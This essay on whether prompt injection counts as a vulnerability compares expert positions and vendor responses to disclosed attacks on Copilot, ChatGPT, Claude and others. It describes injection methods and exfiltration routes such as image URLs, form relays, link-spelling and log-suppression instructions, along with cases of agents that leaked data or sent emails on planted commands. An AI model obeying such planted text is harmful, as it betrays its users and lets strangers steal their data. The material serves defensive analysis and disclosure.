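Google and Microsoft judge a prompt injection mainly by what the attacker gains from it. Some security researchers go further and argue that the injection itself is usually not a vulnerability. Others agree with them about how the attack works but reply that a flaw nobody can patch is still a vulnerability.

### One sequence of tokens

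A language model processes *tokens*, short pieces of text that software has converted to numbers. When the employee asks for her morning summary, the assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, her request and the text of her emails into a single sequence, $t_1$ to $t_n$. From this sequence the model calculates how likely each possible next token is:

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n).$$

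The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. If the new tokens form a request to send an email, the software sends one.

A language model processes an attacker's text in the same way as the developer's instructions. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a user's request and an attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens". Nothing in the model's calculation specifies, for example, that the first 200 tokens may give instructions and tokens 900 to 950 may not. Developers try to convey this distinction with markers in the sequence that show where each party's text begins, and with training that teaches the model to give the developer's text priority. Both make the model less likely to obey the attacker, but neither guarantees that it won't, because the markers are also tokens and the training only changes the probabilities of the model's outputs.

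Models may also rely less on the markers than on how a text sounds. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that Willison summarised in June 2026, tests this. In one example, a user asks for a guide to making an illegal drug and mentions wearing a green shirt. The user then claims, in a passage written in the style of the model's private reasoning, that policy allows such help if the user is wearing green. This could override some models' training, even though the passage was in the user's part of the prompt. Rewording such passages to remove the style but keep the meaning cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. The example is a jailbreak, but the same confusion would help a stranger whose email reads like something the assistant's developer wrote.

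### Why programmers could fix SQL injection

SQL injection, an attack on databases, looks very similar. Suppose a webmail site lets Ana search her messages by sender, and its programmer builds the database command by pasting whatever she types between the last two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM messages WHERE owner = 'ana' AND sender = '...'`

Someone who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's messages. Text that should have been data becomes part of a command, as in the mailbox attack.

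The remedy is a *parameterised query*. The programmer writes the command with placeholders and passes the typed text separately. The database fixes the structure of the command without using that text, so it searches for a sender named `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds no match. The programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the December 2025 NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Researchers have tried to detect injections, to train models to prioritize instructions over data, and to mark the data for the model. In his view, all of these methods try to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. He writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare after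 a decade of data leaks had led to better defaults. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection, and this time there may be no equivalent fix to end it.

### The case that injection is only a way in

Thacker draws a different conclusion from the same facts in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*. He is a bug bounty hunter who used to treat prompt injection as a vulnerability that vendors could fix, but he now calls it a delivery mechanism. He estimates, without a supporting count, that in around 95% of cases the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an attacker has misled it.

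Thacker describes three bugs in an imagined application for chatting with one's email, much like the mailbox assistant. In each, a stranger sends an email containing instructions for the model, and the user then asks for a summary. In the first, the model adds an image to the summary and puts the summary's text in the image's web address, so the user's browser sends that text to the attacker when it loads the image. The developer can fix this by blocking images from unknown sites. In the second, the model emails the summary to the attacker, and the fix is to ask the user for approval before sending any email. In the third, the model visits the attacker's web page and includes the summary in the address. The developer can remove web access, ask for approval, or let the model open only addresses that the user supplied.

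All three use almost identical injected text, but they are different bugs. Asking the user for approval could stop any of them, but the developer would have to add that step in a different place each time, and blocking images does not stop outgoing email. Thacker complains that some bounty managers treat such reports as duplicates because they all contain the words "prompt injection". He advises researchers to name the action instead, as in "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

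Later incidents support him on this point. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on Superhuman, an email product, in which a planted email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker. Superhuman already restricted which sites could supply images, but its list of allowed sites included a Google domain that also hosts forms, and a form can store data sent in its web address. In July he described a gap in Anthropic's Claude. Its web tool blocked addresses the model had made up but followed links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for every letter and got Claude to spell out a user's name by following one link after another. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow such links. In both cases engineers could identify and change a faulty rule, but the model still processes planted text the same way.

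Thacker allows exceptions, such as a company that uses a model to review its security logs and raise alerts. If an attacker can write text into the logs that makes the model ignore a break-in, restricting the model's actions won't help, because the harm comes from the model failing to raise an alert. A person could check every log entry, but then the company wouldn't need the model. Thacker also includes applications in which a model makes critical decisions from user input alone, without oversight. In such cases, he says, prompt injection is probably a vulnerability in its own right, and developers can only reduce the risk and accept what remains.

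Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* reports an incident similar to the log example. The French technical director of the security company Check Point described attackers who hid an instruction in the technical headers of a web request. It told a company's log-reading agent to stop recording traffic from one address for ten minutes, and the agent did. The company is unnamed, so nobody else can check the story. If the story is accurate, it fits Thacker's main rule better than his exception, because the company could have denied the agent permission to switch off logging.

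The exceptions may cover more than 5% of cases. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, in which an applicant hides a line telling the model to approve him. No data leaves and no tool runs, but the score, which is all the system produces, is wrong. The mailbox assistant has a milder form of this problem, because even with all three of Thacker's fixes in place, a stranger's email could make the morning summary leave out a warning from the bank. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in the help text for Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI warns that an injection could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response".

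### A vulnerability without a patch

In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) replied to Thacker, mainly using the analogy of the Pope, who has to walk through crowds. An attacker might use poison or a gun, but Miessler also counts being close to thousands of strangers as a vulnerability, even though the Pope's work requires it and his guards have to accept it. Similarly, an application built on a language model has to take in text that may contain hostile commands. The people responsible for the application may have to accept that, but they should still count it in the total risk.

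One objection is that the Pope's closeness to a crowd is only exposure, and that the vulnerability would be poor screening or missing bulletproof glass. Miessler answers that people who call something a vulnerability keep looking for ways around it. The Pope could appear as a hologram or use a body double, and engineers might invent signed instructions or hardware that separates instructions from data. This is a practical reason to prefer the word, but it doesn't show that the word is accurate. The word's effect on research also seems doubtful. *Unpacking Prompt Injection* (Williams, 2026) reports that Willison has called prompt injection "an inherent property of how these models work". He has still spent years promoting designs that limit the damage.

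Miessler's stronger argument is that prompt injection should get the same label as SQL injection, because both come from mixing commands and data. The security industry treats SQL injection as a vulnerability, not merely as a route for attacks. Miessler cites CWE-89, SQL injection's entry in MITRE's catalogue, but that catalogue lists *weaknesses*, or types of flaw. In MITRE's terms, the vulnerability is the badly built search box on Ana's webmail site. The parallel therefore supports calling prompt injection a weakness and the leaking mailbox assistant a vulnerability, which is close to Thacker's view.

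The comparison creates a difficulty for Thacker. Nobody asks a database maker to fix SQL injection, because the maker already provides parameterised queries and the website's programmer only has to use them. A company that builds an assistant on another developer's model gets no such tool from that developer. It can block each route out of the system, but it can't stop a stranger's text from influencing the model.

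Miessler concedes that bounty programmes may reasonably require researchers to demonstrate an attack and its impact, since the programmes exist to find specific, urgent problems. A company's own security engineers have a wider job. He also agrees with David C that prompt injection is worse than SQL injection because ordinary language offers nothing like a parameterised query. Miessler uses the comparison with SQL injection to decide what to call the problem, whereas David C warns against it because engineers who accept it may look for a fix that doesn't exist.

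### The NCSC's confusable deputy

David C's NCSC post repeatedly calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, yet people often cite the NCSC for the view that it isn't one. Williams, for example, summarises the NCSC's warning as "a design limitation, not a defect", a phrase that doesn't appear in the post. An earlier NCSC article described "vulnerability to 'prompt injection'" as one of the most widely reported weaknesses of language models.

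The post is mainly about how to manage the problem. Security engineers use the term *confused deputy* for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The mailbox assistant is one, since it can read the contracts and the stranger can't. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, for example by making it check whom it is acting for. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks no fix will make it reliably tell the two parties apart.

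He therefore tells designers to assume that an attacker who can get text to the model can also use every tool connected to it. For the mailbox assistant, the worst outcome is that a stranger can search the employee's messages and send email in her name. Limits on the tools should come from ordinary software that the model can't override. David C recommends giving a model that handles someone's text only that person's privileges, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the assistant couldn't open the contracts or send anything while it processed the stranger's email.

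David C also goes further than Thacker or Miessler by suggesting that a task may be a poor use for a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after all this. By that reasoning, some companies should respond to the mailbox report by switching the assistant off.

### The mailbox under the formal definitions

An assistant that emails contracts to a stranger easily meets the first half of the CVE definition, which concerns exploitable weaknesses in a particular product. The model alone doesn't, because it has no contracts or way to send email until someone builds a product around it.

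The second half, about violating a security policy, is broad enough to include the model's behaviour, but applying it requires deciding whose policy counts. One candidate comes from OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), in which the company says that dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive data "should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards". An assistant that secretly emailed contracts would break that policy, but one that followed the planted instruction only as far as asking the employee "Send these to this address?" would not. OpenAI's stated expectation therefore covers the action and not the injection, as Thacker would prefer.

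VulDB, a vulnerability database, has a shorter definition that gives the same result. It considers a product vulnerable if someone can use it in a way it isn't supposed to allow and this violates confidentiality, integrity or availability.

NIST's guidance on risk assessment fits Miessler's position better. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. MITRE keeps the terms "weakness" and "vulnerability" separate. NIST's definition doesn't require a particular product or a broken policy, so a company assessing its own mailbox assistant can list the model's susceptibility as one vulnerability and the missing confirmation step as another.

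So Thacker and Miessler can both point to an established definition. The CVE Program decides which flaws in which products get a public number, while NIST's guidance helps organisations list everything that might harm them. Each man's wording suits the work he describes, which is bounty reporting for Thacker and assessing total risk for Miessler.

Thacker considers the log reviewer one of the few cases where injection is itself the vulnerability. But a system that looks for intrusions is a detection technique, and the CVE Program's rules normally exclude ways around "inherently imperfect" detection. The vendor could refuse an identifier on that ground. A researcher could answer that a detector that follows an intruder's instructions is fundamentally ineffective, which is an exception under the rules.

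### Who has to do the work

Much of the dispute is about wording. Thacker, Miessler and David C all expect planted instructions to keep working some of the time, and none of them thinks a better-written system prompt will solve the problem. If the mailbox assistant sent email without asking, any of them could support adding a confirmation step. They disagree about who is responsible for what, and about what happens once that step is in place.

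| Position | What is wrong in the mailbox case | Who should act | After the sending bug is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thacker | The assistant can send data out without approval | The assistant's developers | The report is closed |
| Miessler | That, and the model's failure to separate instructions from data | The developers, the company's security engineers and the wider industry | The model's flaw stays on the list of open risks |
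| David C | Untrusted text can reach a confusable model that has privileged tools | The system's designers and whoever owns the risk | The owner monitors what remains, or stops using the model |
| Weakness in MITRE's sense | A known type of flaw appears in a particular product | The product's vendor | The type remains in the catalogue |

The choice matters most when one company makes the model and another makes the assistant. In Thacker's view, a report about the mailbox goes to the assistant's maker, and the model's developer has nothing to fix. The leak is closed quickly, but nobody has a reason to tell the model's developer which wording worked. In Miessler's view, the model's developer also has an open problem, though nobody can require it to invent a new architecture by a deadline in response to a single report.

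The choice also affects how many flaws are counted. Thacker's three email bugs are one flaw exploited in three ways if the injection is the vulnerability, but three separate flaws if the vulnerability is what the application permits. In the second case, a vendor that fixes one has no grounds for rejecting the next as already known.

### Whether developers expect to solve it

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams. It discusses Atlas, a browser in which a model can click and type for the user. In OpenAI's demonstration, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. The Decoder, a news site about AI, called the comparison with scams misleading. A vendor decides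 what its model may do without asking the user, but it has no such control over the people whom scammers deceive.

OpenAI partly accepts this point in a March 2026 post, which compares an agent to a customer service worker who is allowed to issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it caps the refunds in software. OpenAI likewise aims to limit the damage if some attacks succeed.

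Anthropic took a similar position when it released its model Claude Opus 4.5. It called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said no browser agent was immune, but hoped for agents that could do valuable work without significant risk. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, still described the problem as unresolved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel attributed this to models having no reliable way to enforce different privileges within one sequence of tokens.

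Developers sounded more confident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported that a model trained to attack other models almost never succeeded with direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Anthropic reported that no attack on its browser agent had succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

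In August, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for most plans of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. Outside testers had made 720 injection attempts without success. An Anthropic employee joked that the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", a reference to Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation.

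Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. He got the agent to unpack an archive and run a harmless-looking program, which then loaded a malicious file from the same archive. Willison first listed this as a prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't one, because the model never followed a planted instruction. An agent can therefore resist every injection in a test and still run an attacker's code.

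These developers claim low failure rates, not a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives. As those rates fall, "expected behaviour" becomes a weaker reply to a report. A model that obeys most planted instructions is arguably behaving normally when it obeys one more, but if its developer advertises that it resists nearly all of them, the model fails to do what the developer said it would each time an attack succeeds. OpenAI already acts partly on this view. It says in *Understanding prompt injections* that it expects the attacks to continue, and it also offers rewards to researchers who find new ways to carry them out.

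## How vendors have answered reports

Vendors' answers to reports are a better guide to how they classify model manipulation than their written rules, which leave staff a lot of discretion. The closest thing to a controlled comparison dates from 2021, before today's chatbots. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge, with colleagues, reported two closely related attacks, one to makers of programming tools and the other to makers of language-processing models. Most of the toolmakers fixed their products, but almost none of the model makers did.

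### One trick, two industries

Both attacks exploit how computers store text, with a number for each character. The Unicode standard includes invisible characters, characters that look like letters from another alphabet, and characters that switch the display between left-to-right and right-to-left. People see the shapes on the screen while software processes the numbers, so an attacker can write text that software processes differently from how it looks to a reader.

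*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used hidden changes to text to attack natural-language processing (NLP) systems, such as translators and search engines. A single change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three could break most models. Unusually for adversarial examples, the altered text can look exactly like the original, so a comment can pass a hate speech filter and still look like hate speech to readers. The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and on open-source models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face.

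The second attack, Trojan Source, could let a malicious contributor get harmful code past a careful reviewer. Hidden characters that switch text direction make a program look harmless on the screen, but the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, processes the characters in a different order than the one displayed. In the doctoral thesis *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) reports that the attack worked in almost every modern programming language the team tried and that the most common code editors gave no visible warning.

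The team gave the toolmakers up to 99 days' private notice. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, the team notified nineteen suppliers of development tools and four suppliers of large NLP systems before publication. Most of the affected tool teams acted, though some "required a bit of prodding". Of the NLP suppliers, only Google had acted by the time the team gave a talk about the work in 2022.

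Neither account gives a repair rate, but Boucher describes the responses product by product, which allows an estimate.

| | Development tools | NLP systems |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers told in advance | 19 | 4 |
| Repaired at least partly | 11 of 16 named products (69%) | 1 of 4 suppliers (25%) |
| How the team reported | Web forms, email, bounty platforms, CERT/CC | Contacts at the companies |
| Rewards | $11,232 from five organisations | None sought |

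The first percentage is calculated by product because several of the products belong to the same company. It includes the Julia programming language, whose developers weren't on the advance list and acted after publication. Without Julia, the figure is 10 of 15, or 67%. Boucher's abstract mentions patches to "dozens" of products, but the thesis describes only eleven. The second percentage is based on very few suppliers, and *Bad Characters* names five producers of vulnerable systems, not four.

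Many of the repairs were also incomplete. GitHub, which hosts source code, began to warn about direction-switching characters but not about invisible or lookalike ones. Boucher found that Google Translate now resisted invisible and lookalike characters but remained vulnerable to direction-switching ones.

### The same report, read by different people

Boucher's team first sent its report for toolmakers, a two-page summary with suggested defences, to 13 organisations. Four of them received reports through HackerOne and one through Bugcrowd, both outside bug bounty platforms. The platforms often replied within hours but closed many reports as harmless. An engineer later explained that platforms follow the scope each customer sets. Boucher concluded that the platforms are good at recognising familiar flaws, such as buffer overflows, but likely to dismiss new ones.

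The team got around this by asking, through the platform, for one of the vendor's own employees to review the report. Those employees typically decided that it was relevant. Some companies with their own reporting systems also stalled or ignored the report until the team contacted someone it already knew there. Since the flaw was the same whoever reviewed it, a rejection may reflect a contractor's checklist more than the vendor's opinion of its technology.

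Payment was an equally poor guide. Nine of the first 13 organisations had bounty programmes, and five of those paid bounties of $525 to $5,000. Two of the five had at first declined because the report didn't fit their programme. Two organisations told later also had bounty programmes but paid nothing. Across all 19 recipients, commercial firms were more likely to pay than non-profit projects, with a correlation of 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet the developers of Rust, an open-source programming language, were among the most eager to repair the problem and released a compiler warning the day the attack became public.

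Many of the recipients were CVE Numbering Authorities and could have assigned a CVE identifier, but none did. Boucher suspects that companies don't want their names on a flaw that affects a whole industry. The team instead asked MITRE, which issued two identifiers on the same day, recorded against the Unicode standard. Vendors paid noticeably more attention once the team added the identifiers to its existing messages, although Boucher's impression was that MITRE took no view on whether the problem was a vulnerability.

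### Different reasons for "not a bug"

Some toolmakers refused to change anything. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug". It argued that the problem was code written to confuse reviewers, and that the Java team doesn't provide review tools. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, also said it wasn't a bug. They added that Node.js would find the hidden characters only while a program was running, when a false alarm does more damage than during compilation. They recommended that users scan their code with other tools.

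Oracle's answer is about responsibility, while Node.js's is closer to accepting a risk because prevention would be too burdensome, though a count of "not a bug" replies would group the two together. Python's developers indicated that a future version might address the attacks. The developers of Go and C# gave the team no commitment and didn't repair the flaw, but that doesn't mean they thought nothing was wrong.

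Oracle was right that a reviewing tool can block the attack, but the Rust developers showed that a compiler can too. Boucher points out that the makers of compilers and reviewing tools can therefore blame each other. The same can happen with prompt injection when one company makes the model and another makes the assistant. However, nobody can reliably detect every sentence that might mislead a model, whereas the Rust developers could reliably detect the dangerous characters.

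### Why the model makers did so little

In a thesis submitted more than two years after the NLP vendors learned of the attacks, Boucher reported that "virtually no changes" had followed, apart from Google's. Microsoft was said to be working on a fix in 2022, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, but Boucher doesn't report one. Piao and colleagues cite the case as an example of how difficult it is to report AI flaws to major vendors.

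Boucher suggests several explanations. Retraining a large model takes time and money. Operating system developers expect to ship urgent patches, but data scientists have a different culture, and users expect less dependability from data scientists' products. The press also paid far more attention to the attack on source code. Security staff and NLP staff may each expect the other group to solve the problem, even within a single company. Model builders and security staff showed the same habit in interviews.

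The cost of retraining can't be the whole explanation, because the team had proposed defences that don't require it. One was to clean the text before it reaches the model. Another was to convert the text to an image and read it back with character recognition, which keeps only what a person would see. Cleaning can remove direction-switching characters that some languages need, and character recognition makes mistakes. But Google's partial repair suggests that at least part of the problem was manageable.

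Responses also varied within Microsoft and Google. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, now highlights the hidden characters in red, while Boucher saw no change in the company's NLP systems. Google partly repaired Translate, but the developers of Go, a language created at Google, made no commitment. This variation suggests that the team responsible for a product mattered more than the company's general attitude to security.

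The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because the two groups weren't notified in the same way. The toolmakers received reports through official channels, a publication date, help from CERT/CC and, eventually, CVE identifiers. For the NLP vendors, Boucher's team only notified people it could reach at the companies, because it didn't think bounty programmes would accept such reports. Even the toolmakers often needed a second approach before they acted. Some of the gap between 69% and 25% may therefore come from the difference in reporting.

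Partial repairs were available in this case, but most vendors didn't make them. This weakens the argument vendors sometimes make that they leave manipulation unrepaired because nobody can repair it. There is also no record that these vendors called the behaviour normal. They may not have classified it at all, like the companies in the interview studies where nobody was responsible for the risk.

### Microsoft's two answers about Copilot

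Reports about Microsoft's Copilot assistants allow a closer comparison because they involve the same vendor and similar products. Microsoft accepted EchoLeak, the hidden email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a critical vulnerability but took about five months to fix it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, then found related security issues in May. Aim, the security company that found EchoLeak, withheld its research until Microsoft had finished the fix.

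Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database both treated EchoLeak as a vulnerability rather than normal behaviour, but they disagreed about its severity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 9.3 and the database scored it 7.5, which counts as high. Both recorded an information leak that an attacker could cause over a network, without special privileges or any action by the victim.

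Microsoft gave a different answer to John Russell, a security engineer who reported four problems in Copilot. It decided that none of them was a vulnerability under its published criteria. TecnetOne, a security company's blog, describes the problems. Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal Copilot's system prompt. He got a forbidden type of file past the upload filter by encoding it as ordinary text. He also ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

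The dispute became widely known through a BleepingComputer article of 6 January 2026. Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, summarised the article and carried Microsoft's statement. Microsoft thanked the researcher, said the reports were out of scope and listed several possible grounds for such a decision: nobody has crossed a security boundary, the effect is limited to the environment of the person making the request, or the exposed information is low-privilege and Microsoft doesn't consider its exposure a vulnerability. Microsoft didn't specify in the statement which ground applied to which report.

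These grounds match Microsoft's published rules on system prompts and on answers that only the attacker sees. OWASP similarly says the danger with system prompts comes from what they contain or protect, such as a password or a rule that controls access.

Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refuses inputs that Copilot accepts, so the weakness must lie in Microsoft's checks and not in language models generally. This is a good argument against calling the behaviour unavoidable, although a model that refuses one wording may accept another. But it doesn't address the reasons in Microsoft's statement, because Copilot could have unusually poor checks and still expose nothing that belongs to anyone else.

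Of Russell's reports, the one about the upload filter is the hardest to dismiss. Microsoft had decided to bar users from uploading certain files, and a filter that enforces this decision looks like part of an explicit policy. But the CVE definition also requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it is unclear what harm the disguised file could do inside the user's own session. If the filter is meant to keep dangerous files away from Microsoft's servers or other customers, showing that such a file could reach them would make Russell's case much stronger. If it is meant only to limit users to supported formats, getting around it is closer to an ordinary quality problem.

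Microsoft said the reports fell outside its criteria for vulnerabilities, which leaves open whether it sees such behaviour as normal or as a minor problem to improve later. Mynavi News, which carries the statement, goes further and interprets Microsoft's position as a claim that, without a concrete exploit, the behaviour is an unavoidable characteristic of AI. In an earlier explanation of its defences, Microsoft (2025) said that indirect prompt injection is a risk whenever an attacker controls part of a model's input, and then discussed stolen data as one of the "specific security impacts" that could follow. Microsoft's answers to Aim and Russell are consistent with this distinction between a general weakness and a particular vulnerability.

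A third case from the same month supports this reading. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot in which clicking a link to Microsoft's own site could start a hidden exchange between Copilot and the attacker's server. The exchange continued even after the victim closed the chat. Copilot had a safeguard against leaks, but it covered only the first request. The security news site Red Hot Cyber dates the report to 31 August 2025 and the fix to 13 January 2026, a week after the article about Russell.

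Reprompt and Russell's injections both worked because Copilot couldn't reliably separate a user's instructions from anyone else's text. Microsoft classified them differently despite this shared cause. It fixed the product when a stranger could use the behaviour to steal a victim's data, but declined to act when researchers could show effects only on their own sessions.

### Fixes that close one route

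Microsoft has continued to receive reports that it accepts. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Microsoft 365 Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The victim had to click the link to send the data. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, about six months before Aim reported EchoLeak, which achieved a similar result without a click.

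In June 2026, Microsoft patched SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis, the security company that had also found Reprompt, showed that an attacker could use it to obtain emails and login codes. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 in an AI-generated entry, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). The entry says that the attack directly caused harm, but a news article reposted on SoylentNews describes a proof of concept by researchers.

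SearchLeak got past two safeguards. One took effect only after Copilot had begun to display its answer, too late to stop the leak. The other restricted which websites Copilot's output could contact, but the permitted sites included one that the attackers could use as a relay. An engineer can fix both safeguards, as in the Superhuman case, but the article that SoylentNews reposted attributes the repeated failures to the model's underlying confusion of instructions and data.

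Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, even though the victim had to click a link, which would normally make the flaw Important under the company's published classification. Microsoft's staff may have used other criteria or considered login codes especially valuable.

Varonis then found CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that let Copilot leak sensitive data, partly by planting false entries in its long-term memory. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that Microsoft had patched CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) on its own servers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, covers three more methods that resemble one another and are collectively called ReLeak.

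The ShadowLeak attack used hidden instructions in an email to make ChatGPT's research agent search the victim's Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the data left from OpenAI's servers, not the victim's computer, so an employer's monitoring software could miss it. OpenAI received the report in June 2025, fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged the fix in September. By January 2026, The Hacker News had reported on ZombieAgent, a variant that used ChatGPT's connections to other applications.

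Each repair still closed a route that an attacker could have used, but the repairs aren't quick. Microsoft took about five months each to fix the flaw from February 2024 and EchoLeak, and 135 days to fix Reprompt, even though a vendor can change a hosted service without waiting for customers to install anything.

### Expected behaviour upstream, vulnerabilities downstream

The clearest recent example of a vendor answering a report with "expected behavior" concerns the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other applications. The security company OX Security contacted Anthropic about the protocol on 7 January 2026. According to anim.hr (2026), a blog that summarises OX Security's findings, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was by design. Anthropic updated its documentation but didn't change the protocol, which left developers who build on it responsible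 for using it safely.

OX Security wanted Anthropic to phase out a type of connection that passes on commands without checking them, and to isolate commands within the protocol itself. The dispute is mainly about conventional software, since the protocol's design can be unsafe even if nobody manipulates a model, but it shows what happens after a supplier calls a behaviour expected. Several products that use the protocol, including Agent Zero, GPT Researcher and DocsGPT, received their own CVE identifiers with critical ratings. The blog puts the total reach at more than 150 million package downloads and over 7,000 publicly accessible servers.

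Anthropic's position resembles that of the designers of C, who leave it to programmers to prevent buffer overflows. A protocol that can start programs is useful, and some applications may need it to do so. The main argument for changing the protocol is that one safer default upstream could protect thousands of products, whereas documentation helps only if every developer reads and follows it. The NCSC's history of SQL injection supports OX Security on this point, because better defaults eventually made those attacks rare. However, a safer default could break products that depend on the present behaviour, harming developers who have done nothing wrong.

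Other vendors have paid for a report without creating a public record. In April 2026, The Register reported on attacks against coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The companies paid rewards of $100, $1,337 and $500 respectively, but the flaws received no CVE. A payment shows that a vendor found the report useful, but not whether the staff saw a defect in the product or wanted to encourage a researcher whose finding fell outside the usual categories. Some organisations repaired their products in response to Trojan Source but paid nothing.

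### A leak without a manipulated model

*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a *side-channel* attack on language models, in which an observer learns something private from a system's outward behaviour, such as the size and timing of encrypted messages, without reading the messages. The attacker doesn't change the model's input, and the model gives its normal answer, so the response to this attack helps to show whether vendors answer reports differently because a model was manipulated or because the product uses AI.

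OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft Azure, xAI, Meta and other vendors worked with the researchers to address the findings. They could have called this expected behaviour too, because many chatbots send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, which naturally creates some pattern in the traffic. But engineers already know this type of flaw from conventional encryption, and they can disguise the pattern without retraining the model, for example by padding the messages. The victim is also a user whose privacy the vendor has promised to protect.

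This suggests that vendors don't treat a flaw as unrepairable just because it involves a language model. They respond more readily when they recognise the type of flaw, know how to reduce it and can see that it harms a customer. Vendors knew at least partly how to reduce the flaw described in Bad Characters, but the people who maintained the models were unfamiliar with it, and its victims were often third parties, such as the targets of hate speech that passed a filter.

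The two disclosures also differed in who made contact. A member of Microsoft's Security Response Center helped manage the notifications for Whisper Leak. Vendors may be quicker to answer a colleague in their own field than a university group that writes to whichever employees it knows. The paper thanks only vendors that cooperated, so its list can't be used to calculate a response rate.

### Which cases become public

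Publicised disputes are not a representative sample of reports. A flaw that a vendor accepts and quietly repairs may never produce an article, and neither may a report that its author drops after a rejection. A researcher who disputes a rejection has more reason to write about it. Security companies such as Aim and Varonis also benefit from publicising dramatic attacks on famous products. Piao and colleagues note that earlier research found bug hunters often frustrated by slow responses, limited feedback and disputes over severity, and frustrated people are more likely to speak out. Calculating a vendor's acceptance rate would require the number of reports it received and its decision on each.

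The table compares the public cases. For the repaired flaws, the third column gives the demonstrated effect because it is usually easier to establish than the vendor's private reasoning.

| Report | Vendor's answer | Stated reason or demonstrated effect | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Source, tools that acted | Treated as a defect | Hidden characters deceive code reviewers | Warnings, visible markers or partial blocks |
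| Trojan Source, Java | "Not a Bug" | Java's developers don't provide review tools | Nothing in Java |
| Trojan Source, Node.js | Not a bug | False alarms would disrupt running programs | Advice to use scanning tools |
| Bad Characters, NLP vendors | No classification on record | Hidden characters break translation and filters | Partial repair at Google only |
| Copilot email attack, 2024 | Defect | Inbox data leaks after a click | Fixed in about five months |
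| EchoLeak, Copilot | Defect, critical | Data leaks without a click | Fixed in about five months |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | Defect | Gmail data leaks from OpenAI's servers | Fixed within about two months |
| Reprompt, Copilot | Defect | Personal data leaks after one click | Fixed in 135 days |
| Russell's reports, Copilot | Out of scope | Criteria require a crossed boundary or harm to others | No repair announced with the decision |
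| SearchLeak, Copilot | Defect, critical | Emails and login codes leak after a click | Patched in June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, Copilot | Defect | Sensitive data leaks, partly through altered memory | Patched on Microsoft's servers |
| Model Context Protocol | Expected behaviour | The design leaves safe use to developers | Documentation only |
| Coding agents, April 2026 | Rewarded, no CVE | Attacks on three vendors' agents | Rewards of $100 to $1,337 |
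| Whisper Leak | Treated as a defect by cooperating vendors | Encrypted traffic reveals private information | Vendors worked with the researchers on defences |

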